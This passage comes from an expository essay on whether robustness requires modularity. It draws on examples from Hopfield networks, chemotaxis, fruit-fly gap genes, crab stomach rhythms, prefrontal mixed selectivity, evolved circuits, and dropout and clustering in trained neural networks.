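When there are too many errors, mixing message bits in shared checks can spread the damage to bits that were correct. If the first and second message bits both flip, check A passes while B and C fail. An error in the third bit alone would produce the same pattern, so the decoder wrongly flips the third bit. In the repetition code, errors in the copies of one message bit can never affect another.

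The Hamming code still stores each message bit in its own position, and only the check bits combine several message bits. But one can assign the same 16 seven-bit words to the 16 possible messages differently, so that reading any message bit requires combining several stored bits. The new code still corrects any single error, because that depends on how much the words differ, not on which messages they represent. Codes also arose without a designer in the networks that McCourt and colleagues evolved under noise, and dropout may encourage them in trained networks.

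### A memory stored in every connection

The clearest counterexample is a network that the physicist John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, proposed as a model of memory. It stores patterns and can recall a whole pattern from a damaged or incomplete version. In the form that Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, analyse, each neuron is in state +1 or −1, and a pattern is a list of states, one for each neuron. Every neuron connects to every other, and the weight of the connection between two neurons is

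w = Σ xy

where the sum runs over all the stored patterns, and x and y are the states of the two neurons in each pattern. A pattern therefore adds 1 to the weight if the two neurons agree in it and subtracts 1 if they differ. If they agree in 12 patterns out of 20 and differ in eight, the weight is 4. Nothing about the number 4 reveals which patterns contributed what, and all 20 patterns share every connection.

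To recall a pattern, each neuron multiplies the state of every other neuron by the weight of the connection between them and adds up the results. Its state then becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if negative.

Whether this works depends on how strongly the right pattern stands out from the others. Suppose the network has N neurons and P randomly chosen patterns, and someone deletes connections at random so that only a fraction c remains. Each neuron then has about cN connections. Put the network in one of its stored patterns and consider a neuron whose correct state is +1. (The reasoning for −1 is the same with the signs reversed.)

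The stored pattern contributes xy to each weight, where x is the neuron's own state in the pattern and y is the other neuron's. The neuron multiplies this by y, which gives xy² = x because y² is always 1. Since x is +1, each of the cN connections pushes the neuron by 1 toward its correct state, and the total push, called the signal, is cN.

The other P − 1 patterns also contribute to every weight, but in the present state each contribution is as likely to be −1 as +1. There are cN(P − 1) of these random terms. They average zero, and their sum typically strays from zero by the square root of their number, so the noise is √(cN(P − 1)). Dividing the signal by the noise gives

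cN / √(cN(P − 1)) = √(cN/(P − 1))

With 1,000 neurons, 20 patterns and all the connections, the ratio is √(1000/19), or about 7.3. Deleting half the connections lowers it to √(500/19), or about 5.1. If the noise follows a bell curve, one can also calculate how many neurons will be wrong after a single step.

| Connections kept | Signal-to-noise ratio | Expected number of wrong neurons out of 1,000 |
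|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3 | Less than 0.000001 |
| 50% | 5.1 | About 0.0001 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 11 |

The network can lose half its connections and still hold every pattern almost perfectly, although no connection belongs to a single memory. It also tolerates errors in its starting state, since the ratio is still about 4.1 when 10% of the neurons start in the wrong state and half the connections are missing. Bhattacharjee and Martin simulated networks of 200 to 400 neurons with a fifth of the connections deleted and a fifth of the neurons starting in the wrong state, and these networks behaved much as the theory predicts.

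In Hopfield's original network, signals travel both ways between any two neurons. Hopfield also tested the network with one direction removed from every pair. In theory, this divides the ratio by √2, the same reduction as deleting half the connections at random, and the simulations matched this prediction.

Modular wiring would not make this memory more robust. Cutting the network into two groups of 500 neurons removes half its connections and lowers the ratio to about 5.1, just as deleting the same number at random does. But the two halves could then settle into different memories. With 20 groups of 50, the ratio falls to 1.6, and about 5% of the neurons would be wrong after one step. Selection for accurate recall would therefore favour keeping the connections between groups.

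Ablation also reveals no functional modules, since no group of neurons can be removed to erase one memory and spare the others. Silencing any 100 neurons removes a tenth of every pattern and lowers the ratio for the remaining neurons from 7.3 to 6.9.

The memories do share a limited capacity. Hopfield found that a network of N neurons can hold about 0.15N patterns before errors become severe, which is 150 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Beyond this capacity, adding patterns eventually makes all of them irretrievable, unless the network has a way to forget old ones. Deleting connections reduces the capacity in proportion, so a 1,000-neuron network with half its connections could hold about 75 patterns. Patterns that are too similar also tend to merge.

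The Hopfield memory proves that robustness to lost connections and damaged inputs does not require modules. It is weak evidence of what evolution or training tends to produce, because its weights come from a formula.

### Does the memory still come apart into patterns?

A defender of decomposability could reply that the patterns are the Hopfield memory's simple pieces. The table of weights is a sum of 20 tables, one per pattern, and Bhattacharjee and Martin draw it this way. Anyone who knows a pattern can erase it by subtracting its xy from every weight. This slightly improves the other memories, raising their ratio from 7.3 to 7.5. Erasing a second pattern the same way would complete a double dissociation, with patterns in place of groups of neurons.

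The reply is correct, but it supports decomposability, not modularity. The patterns are separate but share the same components, as the notes of a chord share a loudspeaker cone. Someone who looked for modules by sorting the neurons into groups would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the network is impossible to understand.

Even so, the patterns do not explain everything the network does. The weights are a sum of contributions from each pattern, but each neuron reduces its total input to +1 or −1, so the network's behaviour is not a sum of separate contributions. Whether one memory is stable depends on how many others there are and how closely they resemble it.

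Someone who has only the weights must first find the stored patterns. One way is to start the network in random states and see where it settles. When Hopfield did this with 30 neurons and five patterns, about 85% of trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, in which every neuron has the opposite state. Another 5% ended very close to one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states that nobody had stored and that had no obvious meaning. An investigator who treated every stable state as a memory would be wrong about some of them.

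### Feedback without spare copies

Votes, codes and Hopfield memories all hold the same information in more than one place. A system with feedback can be robust without this duplication, because it measures its own output and adjusts until the output is right.

A well-studied example is chemotaxis, the process by which the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. The cell swims in straight runs, broken up by tumbles that send it off in random directions. It is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends, so it tracks whether conditions improve as it swims, and tumbles less often when they do. If the food then stays at the new level, the tumbling rate returns to its old value within minutes, so the cell can detect the next change. Biologists call this return exact adaptation. It works across a 100,000-fold range of concentrations, according to the *Biocircuits* textbook chapter *Exact adaptation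 in the chemotaxis pathway*.

Active receptors on the cell make it tumble. Food molecules make the receptors less active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds the tags, and another, CheB, removes them. Earlier models produced exact adaptation only if these reactions had precisely the right rates. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that avoids such fine-tuning. CheR works at a constant rate, and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In simplified notation, the number of tags changes at the rate

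a − bA/(K + A)

where A is the number of active receptors, a is the rate at which CheR adds tags, b is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is a constant. The number stops changing when A = aK/(b − a), which does not contain the concentration of food.

For example, let a = 1, b = 3 and K = 10, so that A settles at 5. If extra food suddenly halves A to 2.5, CheB removes only 0.6 tags per unit of time while CheR still adds 1. Tags accumulate and reactivate the receptors until A is back at 5. Doubling the amount of CheR, so that a = 2, raises the resting level to 20, but A then returns to 20 after every change in food.

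Engineers call this integral feedback, because the number of tags is a running total, or integral, of past errors. A car's cruise control works similarly if it keeps opening the throttle while the car is too slow. The throttle stops moving only when the error is zero, whatever the slope of the hill. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback, and argued that robust exact adaptation always requires some form of it.

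Barkai and Leibler tested the robustness of a more detailed model by randomly doubling or halving all its reaction rates and protein amounts. More than 80% of the altered models came within 15% of perfect adaptation, but the time they took to adapt varied widely. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) found the same contrast in living bacteria. Changing the protein amounts greatly altered the tumbling rate and the adaptation time, but not the precision of adaptation.

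This robustness covers changes in protein amounts, but not the loss of a protein. Without CheR, nothing adds tags and the cell cannot adapt. Exact adaptation is also an idealisation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for a cell.

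Chemotaxis is a weaker counterexample to modularity than the Hopfield memory, because the feedback loop may itself be a module. Barkai and Leibler call their simplified version an "adaptation module". *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* likewise reports that the cell's robust sensing of changes depends only on the reactions that add and remove tags. Isolating the parts within the loop would be harmful, however, because nothing would correct the output if CheB did not respond to receptor activity.

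Barkai and Leibler also suggest that robustness could help people understand a system without dividing it into modules. A robust property does not depend on exact reaction rates and should be relatively insensitive to what the rest of the cell is doing, so biologists could explain it without measuring every rate or modelling every interaction. This works only for robust properties. Adaptation time is not robust, so predicting how long a particular bacterium takes to adapt would still require those details.

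## Which real systems are robust but entangled?

The Hopfield memory is robust without modules, but a person designed it. Showing the same combination in an organism or an evolved machine requires identifying a function that survives a specific disturbance, showing that the components that perform it also serve other functions, and checking whether another way of dividing the system would reveal modules. Several famous examples fail at least one of these tests.

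### Spare genes and shared work

Organisms often survive the loss of a gene with little visible change. One explanation is redundancy, in which the genome contains a backup copy of the gene. Another is distributed robustness, in which many different parts contribute to a function and the remaining parts compensate for the lost one. In 2005 Andreas Wagner compared the two and argued that distributed robustness is at least as important as redundancy for surviving mutations.

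Backup copies of genes clearly contribute to robustness. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, found that yeast tolerates the loss of a gene more often if the gene has a duplicate, especially a very similar one. They estimated that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the deletions with no visible effect. Distributed robustness could explain some of the rest, but some of the deleted genes may not be needed under laboratory conditions.

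Metabolism provides a clearer example. The bacterium *E. coli* makes much of its NADPH, a molecule it needs for building fats and other materials, using the enzyme glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase. Without this enzyme, the cell still grows almost as fast because it redirects chemicals through other reactions that make NADPH. The enzymes that compensate are not copies of the missing one, and they also have other functions. One of them, isocitrate dehydrogenase, is also part of the cycle of reactions that gives the cell energy. Making NADPH and releasing energy are therefore entangled, and this entanglement makes the supply of NADPH robust. One could still defend modularity by treating all these reactions as one large module, central metabolism, which is distinct from, say, the machinery that copies DNA. That may be right, but it would not help anyone study the two functions separately.

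Gene regulation offers many opportunities for this kind of compensation. Wagner and Wright (2007), in *Alternative routes and mutational robustness in complex regulatory networks*, examined two large gene regulation networks and 15 signalling networks. A regulator that acts on a target indirectly can usually reach it by several routes, through different intermediate regulators. But a second route in the network may not work as a substitute, because the two routes may operate at different times or have opposite effects.

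In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job. Unlike two identical spare tyres, which are redundant, a bus and a bicycle are degenerate, because either can get someone to work but only the bicycle fits down a narrow path and only the bus keeps off the rain. Degenerate parts overlap in one function and differ in others, so a system that relies on them tends to be entangled. Like spare copies, they can also mislead ablation experiments.

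A single organ can be robust in both ways. *Robustness and evolution* (Félix and Wagner, 2008) discusses the vulva of the worm *C. elegans*, which normally develops from three out of six suitable cells. If an experimenter kills one of the three with a laser, a neighbour can take its place, so the cells are redundant. The signals that tell each cell what to become form a network of several pathways, which the worm also uses elsewhere in its body. The spare cells protect the organ if a cell dies, but they wouldn't help if a mutation disabled a signal in all six.

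### Four genes with overlapping jobs

In the early fruit fly embryo, four "gap genes" called *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant* are active in broad, overlapping bands between head and tail. The bands help determine where the body's segments form. The genes respond to proteins whose concentrations vary along the embryo in a pattern the mother sets up, and they also repress one another.

Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, argue that this network is too small and too densely connected to divide into modules by its wiring. They looked for divisions in its behaviour instead. In a computer model fitted to measurements from embryos, they removed one gene at a time and checked at each position whether the others still behaved correctly. Three of the four genes were enough at nearly every position, though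 which three varied by position.

| Position (0% is the head end) | Genes needed | Gene that makes little difference | Edges of the bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | *knirps* | Stay in place |
| 49–59% | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | *giant* | Stay in place up to 52%, drift towards the head beyond it |
| 61–75% | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | *hunchback* | Drift towards the head |

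All three groups have the same pattern of connections. In each, two genes strongly repress each other, so whichever gets ahead shuts off the other, like a switch. Weaker repression runs in a circle around all three genes, so they can become active in turn. The strength of the connections and the proteins from the mother determine whether a group behaves as a switch, which fixes the edges of the bands, or as a cycle, which makes the edges drift.

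Verd and colleagues call these groups dynamical modules because each produces its own behaviour although it shares genes and connections with the others. The front and middle groups pass a version of the double ablation test. In the model, removing *knirps* spares the front and disrupts the middle, while removing *giant* does the reverse. But both groups depend on *hunchback* and *Krüppel*, so removing either gene disrupts both groups. Whether the network counts as functionally modular therefore depends on which genes one removes. The division is also incomplete, since beyond 63% the third group alone no longer reproduces the whole network's behaviour, possibly because it overlaps there with a fourth.

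The network robustly places the line between fixed and drifting edges at 52%, despite variation in Bicoid, one of the proteins from the mother. In the model, the behaviour switches where Bicoid falls below about 15 units. Bicoid's concentration drops from 24 units to 7 between 47% and 61%, so steeply that the typical variation between embryos, about 15%, affects only the nuclei between 51% and 53%. Changes in Caudal, a second protein from the mother, do not move the line.

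The same line is fragile to changes in how the genes affect one another. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita* it lies at about 40%, although this species probably has more Bicoid, which should push it the other way. Verd and colleagues trace part of the difference to *Krüppel*'s repression of *hunchback*, which is negligible in the fruit fly. When they strengthened this repression in the model, the line moved towards the head and then disappeared from the middle group. The front group uses the same connection, but its edges stayed fixed at every strength they tried, because *Krüppel* and *giant* repress each other so strongly. (Moving the line as far as 40% would therefore take further changes.)

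A mutation to a shared connection can thus alter one behaviour and leave another unchanged, which biologists usually expect only from separate modules. This happens because the middle group operates close to a tipping point and the front group does not. The network is easier to understand as a result, since its behaviours can be studied almost one at a time. But the researchers could find these divisions only because they already had an accurate model of the whole network.

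Such partial sharing may be common. Verd and colleagues describe a computer search for gene networks that could each produce two different behaviours. The networks ranged from those with a separate module for each behaviour to those in which the same genes and connections produced both, and most fell in between.

### Rhythms in a crab's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis*, generates two rhythms that move the stomach. Researchers have studied the faster one, the pyloric rhythm, in great detail. Three kinds of neuron fire in a repeating sequence, and their order and timing matter.

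In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with three model neurons, varying the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the neurons. About a fifth produced a similar rhythm, and about 2% also matched the detailed timing measured in real animals. Some circuits with nearly identical rhythms had very different parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports the same pattern in another set of model circuits. The neurons fired in the same order in every circuit, yet seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

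These results show that many different circuits can do the same job, but not that any one of them is robust, since each could still fail if its parameters changed. According to *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, neural systems can withstand some changes to their parameters while being highly sensitive to others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that the rhythm in a model of the pyloric circuit tolerated changes to the connections between neurons better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties.

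Experiments on living crabs provide evidence of robustness. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the important parameters vary two- to sixfold between animals, yet all the animals coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity. Under extreme conditions their rhythms crashed, revealing differences between animals that did not show up under normal conditions.

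The two stomach rhythms also share components. *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* describes a neuron that receives signals from both circuits and can join either rhythm, depending on chemical conditions. But there is also a strong case for modules. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* explains that three electrically linked neurons in the pyloric circuit act as a pacemaker and inhibit the rest, which fire as they recover. The pacemaker sets the rhythm's frequency, while the other neurons' own properties and the strength of the inhibition determine when they fire. On a larger scale, the crab's heartbeat has its own circuit in a different ganglion. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* compared this circuit with the pyloric one and found that both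 withstood large changes in acidity, though they responded differently to extremes.

The crab circuit is a good example of degeneracy, but it is weak evidence against modularity. The parameters that compensate for one another mostly serve a single function, the pyloric rhythm, and a module can have clear boundaries even when the parameters inside it compensate for one another. This compensation does mean that a biologist who measured every parameter in one crab and learned why its circuit works could still be wrong about the next crab.

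### Neurons that respond to combinations

Better evidence of shared components in brains comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that contributes to planning and short-term memory. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) analysed recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other, then had to either recognise the same sequence when it appeared again or reproduce it by looking at the objects in the right order.

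Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular object in one of the two tasks, differently from the sum of their separate responses to the object and the task. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. To see how much information the combinations carried, Rigotti and colleagues altered the data so that no neuron responded more on average in one task than in the other. They could still tell from the neurons' combined activity which task the monkey was doing.

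Mixing of this kind can protect information against noise. Suppose four neurons encode whether an object is a cup or a key, and whether the task is to recognise or reproduce it. In a pure code, there is one neuron each for "cup", "key", "recognise" and "reproduce", so two neurons fire at a time. In a mixed code, each neuron stands for a combination, such as "cup, reproduce", so only one fires at a time. Every neuron is subject to random noise with a standard deviation of 1. To make the comparison fair, suppose the squares of the firing rates add up to 16 in both codes. The two active neurons in the pure code then each fire at √8, or about 2.8, and the single active neuron in the mixed code fires at 4.

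Noise is less likely to turn one message into another if their activity patterns are far apart. In the pure code, changing "cup" to "key" turns one neuron off and another on, so the distance between the two patterns is √(8 + 8) = 4. In the mixed code, the distance between any two patterns is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7. An observer who always chooses the message whose pattern is closest to the actual activity gets at least part of the answer wrong about 4.5% of the time with the pure code and 0.7% with the mixed one. The mixed code is more reliable with the same number of neurons and the same total activity.

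Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) develop this argument in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. They find that mixed codes can make errors orders of magnitude rarer than pure codes do with the same number of spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. But mixed codes can need many more neurons when there is more to represent. Three properties with ten possible values each need 30 neurons in a pure code, but 1,000 in a mixed code that has one neuron for every combination. An error in a mixed code can also be worse. In the example, noise is as likely to change both the object and the task as to change the object alone.

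Brains may use mixed codes for flexibility rather than reliability, an explanation Rigotti and colleagues emphasise. A neuron that simply adds up its inputs and fires above some threshold can use the mixed code to respond to "cup, recognise" and "key, reproduce" but not to the other two combinations. It cannot do this with the pure code, because any weights that make it fire for both of those combinations also make it fire for at least one of the others. An animal that has to learn new rules quickly might therefore benefit from mixed neurons even if they were no more reliable. Johnston and colleagues answer that mixed selectivity also occurs where it does not make any useful response easier to compute, which favours their explanation, reliability.

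Prefrontal neurons therefore come close to being both robust and entangled. The same neurons carry information about objects and tasks, and the animal has to keep track of both despite noise in the neurons' firing. Mathematical models show a benefit from this mixing, but direct evidence that it makes the animals more reliable is missing. Tolerating noise also doesn't imply tolerating damage. If the "cup, reproduce" neuron in the example died, that message would produce only noise, and the observer would have to learn to interpret the absence of a signal as "cup, reproduce".

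### What brain damage removes

The best evidence for modules in the brain comes from damage to particular parts of it. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe who could say little except "tan" but still understood much of what people told him. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage farther back who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. These cases suggest a double dissociation between producing and understanding speech. The boundaries are less clear than the classic account implies, because lasting loss of speech usually requires damage beyond the area named after Broca.

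Brain damage can impair one specific function even if individual neurons respond to mixtures of variables, because the two findings concern different scales. A region can contribute mainly to one broad function while the neurons inside it mix everything that function involves. An electrode in a single prefrontal neuron would detect this mixing, whereas the region's specialisation would become apparent if a stroke destroyed all of it.

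But a specific loss is also evidence against robustness. If destroying a region abolishes fluent speech, then fluent speech is not robust to that damage. Brains cope much better with damage spread thinly over many neurons. In Parkinson's disease, for example, the neurons that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits die gradually, and movement problems usually appear only after a large share, often estimated at half or more, have died. These neurons do similar work, so the survivors can compensate. Brains thus appear to combine specialised regions with robustness inside each region, and that robustness does not depend on the boundaries between regions. When patients recover from a stroke, it is partly because other areas take over some of the lost work, which requires the division of work between regions to change.

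### Circuits that evolved on a chip

Evolved electronics should be easier to judge than brains, because experimenters can probe and rerun everything. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known example, a circuit evolved to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson used a 100-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components and connections can be reset by software. Each cell can act as a simple logic gate. Thompson tested every design on the real chip and gave the circuit no clock, although the cells react in a few billionths of a second and each cycle of the tones lasts 100,000 times longer.

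After 5,000 generations of 50 designs each, the best circuit did the job perfectly with 32 cells. Its wiring was full of feedback loops. Thompson saw no modularity in it, which was unsurprising because nothing in the set-up favoured modules. Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

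This circuit is entangled, but it is not robust to changes in its surroundings. It worked perfectly only within the 10°C temperature range in which the population had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It therefore can't be a counterexample to the claim that robust systems are modular, at least for those disturbances. It is also only partly entangled. Later tests identified a part that oscillates differently after long and short input pulses, and two other parts that turn this difference into a steady output. Nobody could find out how the first part registers the length of a pulse. According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, some of the circuit's mechanisms remained unexplained after months of analysis.

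In 2000 Thompson and Paul Layzell reported a new version of the experiment, this time selecting for robustness. *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009), a student report on the work, describes the set-up. Each design ran on four chips that differed in temperature, power supply and other respects, and its fitness was the worst of its four scores. Unlike in the earlier version, the designs could also use a 6 MHz clock signal or ignore it.

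The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change in output and kept working at −50°C. It was also much easier to analyse. It used the clock, and a standard digital simulator reproduced its behaviour without fine-tuning, whereas simulations of the earlier circuit had failed. One can therefore explain the robust circuit in terms of logic gates and ignore the physics of the particular chip. Its core is just three cells, which change state only if they flip an odd number of times during an input cycle. One tone makes them flip an odd number of times and the other an even number. The remaining cells delay the signal that feeds back into the core, which turns the core's behaviour into a steady output.

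This result supports the optimists. Selection for robustness ruled out mechanisms that depended on the quirks of one chip, and those mechanisms had made the first circuit so hard to understand. However, the clock could also explain the result, because the first circuit had none. Thompson had earlier evolved the original experiment's final population further on five chips under extreme conditions, and Gordon and Bentley report some robustness in four cases out of five. Those circuits would make a better comparison because they descend from the original designs.

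The robust circuit is also easier to understand, but it is not clearly more modular. Its core and delay cells have different roles, but they carry out steps of a single task, and neither does anything useful alone. Gordon and Bentley add that the simulation contained many transient signals, which suggests that the design is one human engineers would not normally consider. Silva and Floriano say that nobody has fully understood its behaviour.

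Circuits can also evolve to survive broken components, and spare parts don't fully explain how. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Masner and colleagues on sorting networks, which put numbers in order. As these networks grew, their robustness to faults first rose and then fell, so unused gates cannot be the only source of that robustness. Kim, Wong and Lipson (2010), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, evolved circuits such as filters to have no single point of failure without relying on redundant copies, and built them to confirm that they were robust. These are engineered cases of distributed robustness, and they are stronger evidence than the tone circuit that robustness doesn't need separate spare modules. Each circuit has only one job, though, so they cannot show whether separate parts would have handled two jobs.

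Robustness to faults sometimes appears even though nobody selects for it. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996) discusses a robot controller that stored its rules in a memory chip. A fault that fixes one bit of the memory has the same effect as a mutation to that bit. Evolution tends to settle on designs that most mutations leave intact, so the controller was fairly robust to such faults. Thompson could not easily produce equally good controllers by other means, so there was no fair baseline for judging how much of this robustness came from evolution.

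In *The evolvability of programmable hardware* (2010), Karthik Raman and Andreas Wagner studied a much larger set of designs, made up of simulated digital circuits with four inputs and four outputs. Such a circuit gives four bits of output for each of 16 possible inputs, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹, functions it might compute. There are about 10⁴⁵ circuits, so a function can have an enormous number of designs. Raman and Wagner changed one gate or connection at a time and found that designs for the same function formed vast connected networks. A circuit could therefore change much of its wiring in small steps and still work after each one.

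The circuits for a given function also varied widely in robustness, measured as the share of single changes that left the function intact. One could therefore test whether robustness implies modularity by taking thousands of circuits that compute the same function, matching them for the number of gates and connections in use, and checking whether the robust ones are more modular than the fragile ones. Functions that divide into independent parts would need separate analysis, because in the evolution experiments noise favoured modules only when the task divided this way.

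## Does training a neural network to be robust separate its functions or spread them?

Two common ways to train a network to be robust are dropout and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. They have different effects on a network, and dropout seems to affect the wiring differently from the features.

### Copies and codes

In Pope's example of 10% dropout, a concept survives 90% of the time if one neuron holds it and 99.9% of the time if any of three can supply it. The gap widens over several layers. With one neuron per layer, the concept gets through ten layers only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With three per layer, it gets through 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰), provided that each layer can restore all three copies from any that survive.

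The copies take up space, since 3,000 neurons can hold only 1,000 concepts if each concept needs three of its own. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much of this cost is avoidable. Let C be the capacity of a layer without dropout, meaning the most information it can pass on reliably. If dropout silences a fraction D of the neurons and the network does nothing to correct the damage, each layer loses a fraction D of whatever reaches it. After N layers the remaining capacity is

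C(1 − D)ᴺ

With the best possible error correction it is

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. For D = 0.1 and N = 10, the network can transmit 0.35C without correction and 0.9C with it. Keeping three copies of everything uses only about a third of C, so much more efficient codes must exist.

Correction can work this well because a silenced neuron outputs exactly zero. If the other neurons never output zero, each zero marks a missing neuron, and missing values are easier to repair than wrong ones. The seven-bit Hamming code, for example, can correct only one wrong bit but can fill in any two missing bits. If dropout silences about 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, a good code lets the other 900 carry the whole message. The next layer can then encode the message again, so the losses do not build up.

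These formulas describe what is possible, but training might not find such a code. Decoding also takes computation, and dropout can silence the neurons that do it. Marshall and Kirchner therefore trained a very deep network to pass its input along under dropout, and estimated how much information about the input each layer retained. After training, the information no longer decayed exponentially with depth, so the network had learned some form of error correction, at least for this simple task.

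They also trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. With more dropout, activity in the middle and later layers varied mainly along a few directions, which is a sign of redundancy. They did not identify the codes these networks used.

Redundancy makes a single neuron a poor guide to any one concept, but it might make a whole layer easier to decode. Marshall and Kirchner argue that a code with no redundancy could be practically impossible to decode. They imagine a network that computes a cryptographic function that is easy to calculate but believed to be very hard to reverse. If the network's last layer keeps only the result, recovering the input from that layer's activations would require reversing the function. Redundancy moves a network away from this extreme. In their experiments, random mixtures of a layer's activations revealed more about the input when the network had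 trained with more dropout.

How much damage a network tolerates may also depend on the input. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) studied language models specialised in eye medicine and mental health. They silenced a layer's most active neurons, a few more at a time, until the model's answer changed. They expected the models to tolerate more losses on questions from their own field, and used this difference to detect questions from outside it. Their detector outperformed simpler versions of the same method, which fits the idea that the models store familiar material more redundantly, though they did not look for redundant copies directly.

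### Dropout and the wiring

Dropout might lead neurons to form more connections, which could blur the boundaries between modules, as the blog post about ants acknowledges. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) raises the same possibility, but in its experiments, networks trained with dropout were more modular than those trained without it. Filan, Casper and colleagues extended these experiments to more kinds of network in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021).

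Filan and colleagues used a computer search to sort each network's neurons into 12 groups, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. They scored the result by its normalised cut, which is the sum of one fraction for each group. The fraction is the total strength of the connections that leave the group, divided by the total strength of all connections at its neurons. Connections inside the group count twice in the second total because both ends are in the group. Dividing the normalised cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, so a lower share means more modular wiring.

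A few strong connections among many weak ones can produce clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 shuffled versions, which had the same weights in each layer but in random positions. The networks in the table had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Dropout silenced half the neurons at a time, and pruning gradually deleted 90% of the connections towards the end of training.

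| Training | Share leaving the group, trained network | Share leaving the group, shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dropout nor pruning | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| Pruning | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |

All five networks in every row were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions. Pruning also made the shuffled networks more clustered, so most of its effect comes from sparsity. Sparsity does not explain most of dropout's effect, because among the pruned networks dropout widened the gap between trained and shuffled versions from 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Networks trained on pictures of clothing showed the same pattern.

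Dropout also affected which connections survived pruning. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the surviving weights, keeping the same connections, networks trained with dropout were still much more clustered than when all the weights were shuffled. This partly supports the idea, raised in the replies to the blog post about ants, that dropout discourages certain connections. But even the most clustered networks in the table were far from having separate parts, since about 70% of a typical group's connection strength went to connections outside the group.

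The effect also depends on the type of network. Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, and Filan and colleagues treated each detector as a node. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, with or without dropout. Among larger convolutional networks trained on colour photographs, all five that were trained with both dropout and pruning were more clustered than all their shuffled versions, but neither method was enough alone.

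Dropout didn't produce clusters when the network failed to learn. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on 60,000 images of random dots with random labels, which were too many to memorise. None of these networks passed the test for clustering, which required a network to be more clustered than all its shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, the networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten passed. Those with dropout got only 21% of the labels right on average, and six passed. So noise during training does not cluster the wiring by itself, and it can prevent clustering by preventing learning.

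The task mattered too, as it did in the evolution experiments. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in a picture. Some networks had to name a digit that appeared on both sides. Others had to add two unrelated digits and give the last digit of the sum, which requires recognising each side separately. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 6 percentage points for addition and 1 for matching digits, but with pictures of clothing it was about 3 points for both tasks.

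### Clustered wiring and spread features

A network's wiring can form modules while each feature is spread across several neurons, because the spreading can happen within a module. Suppose a layer of six neurons has to carry two unrelated signals. If three neurons carry copies of one signal and three carry copies of the other, with no connections between the sets, the wiring has two modules and each signal can survive the loss of any two neurons. Silencing a single neuron would not reveal what it does, but silencing a whole module would destroy one signal and spare the other. Something like this may have happened in Qian and colleagues' experiment, where 5% dropout divided layers of 32 neurons into four modules for four independent functions.

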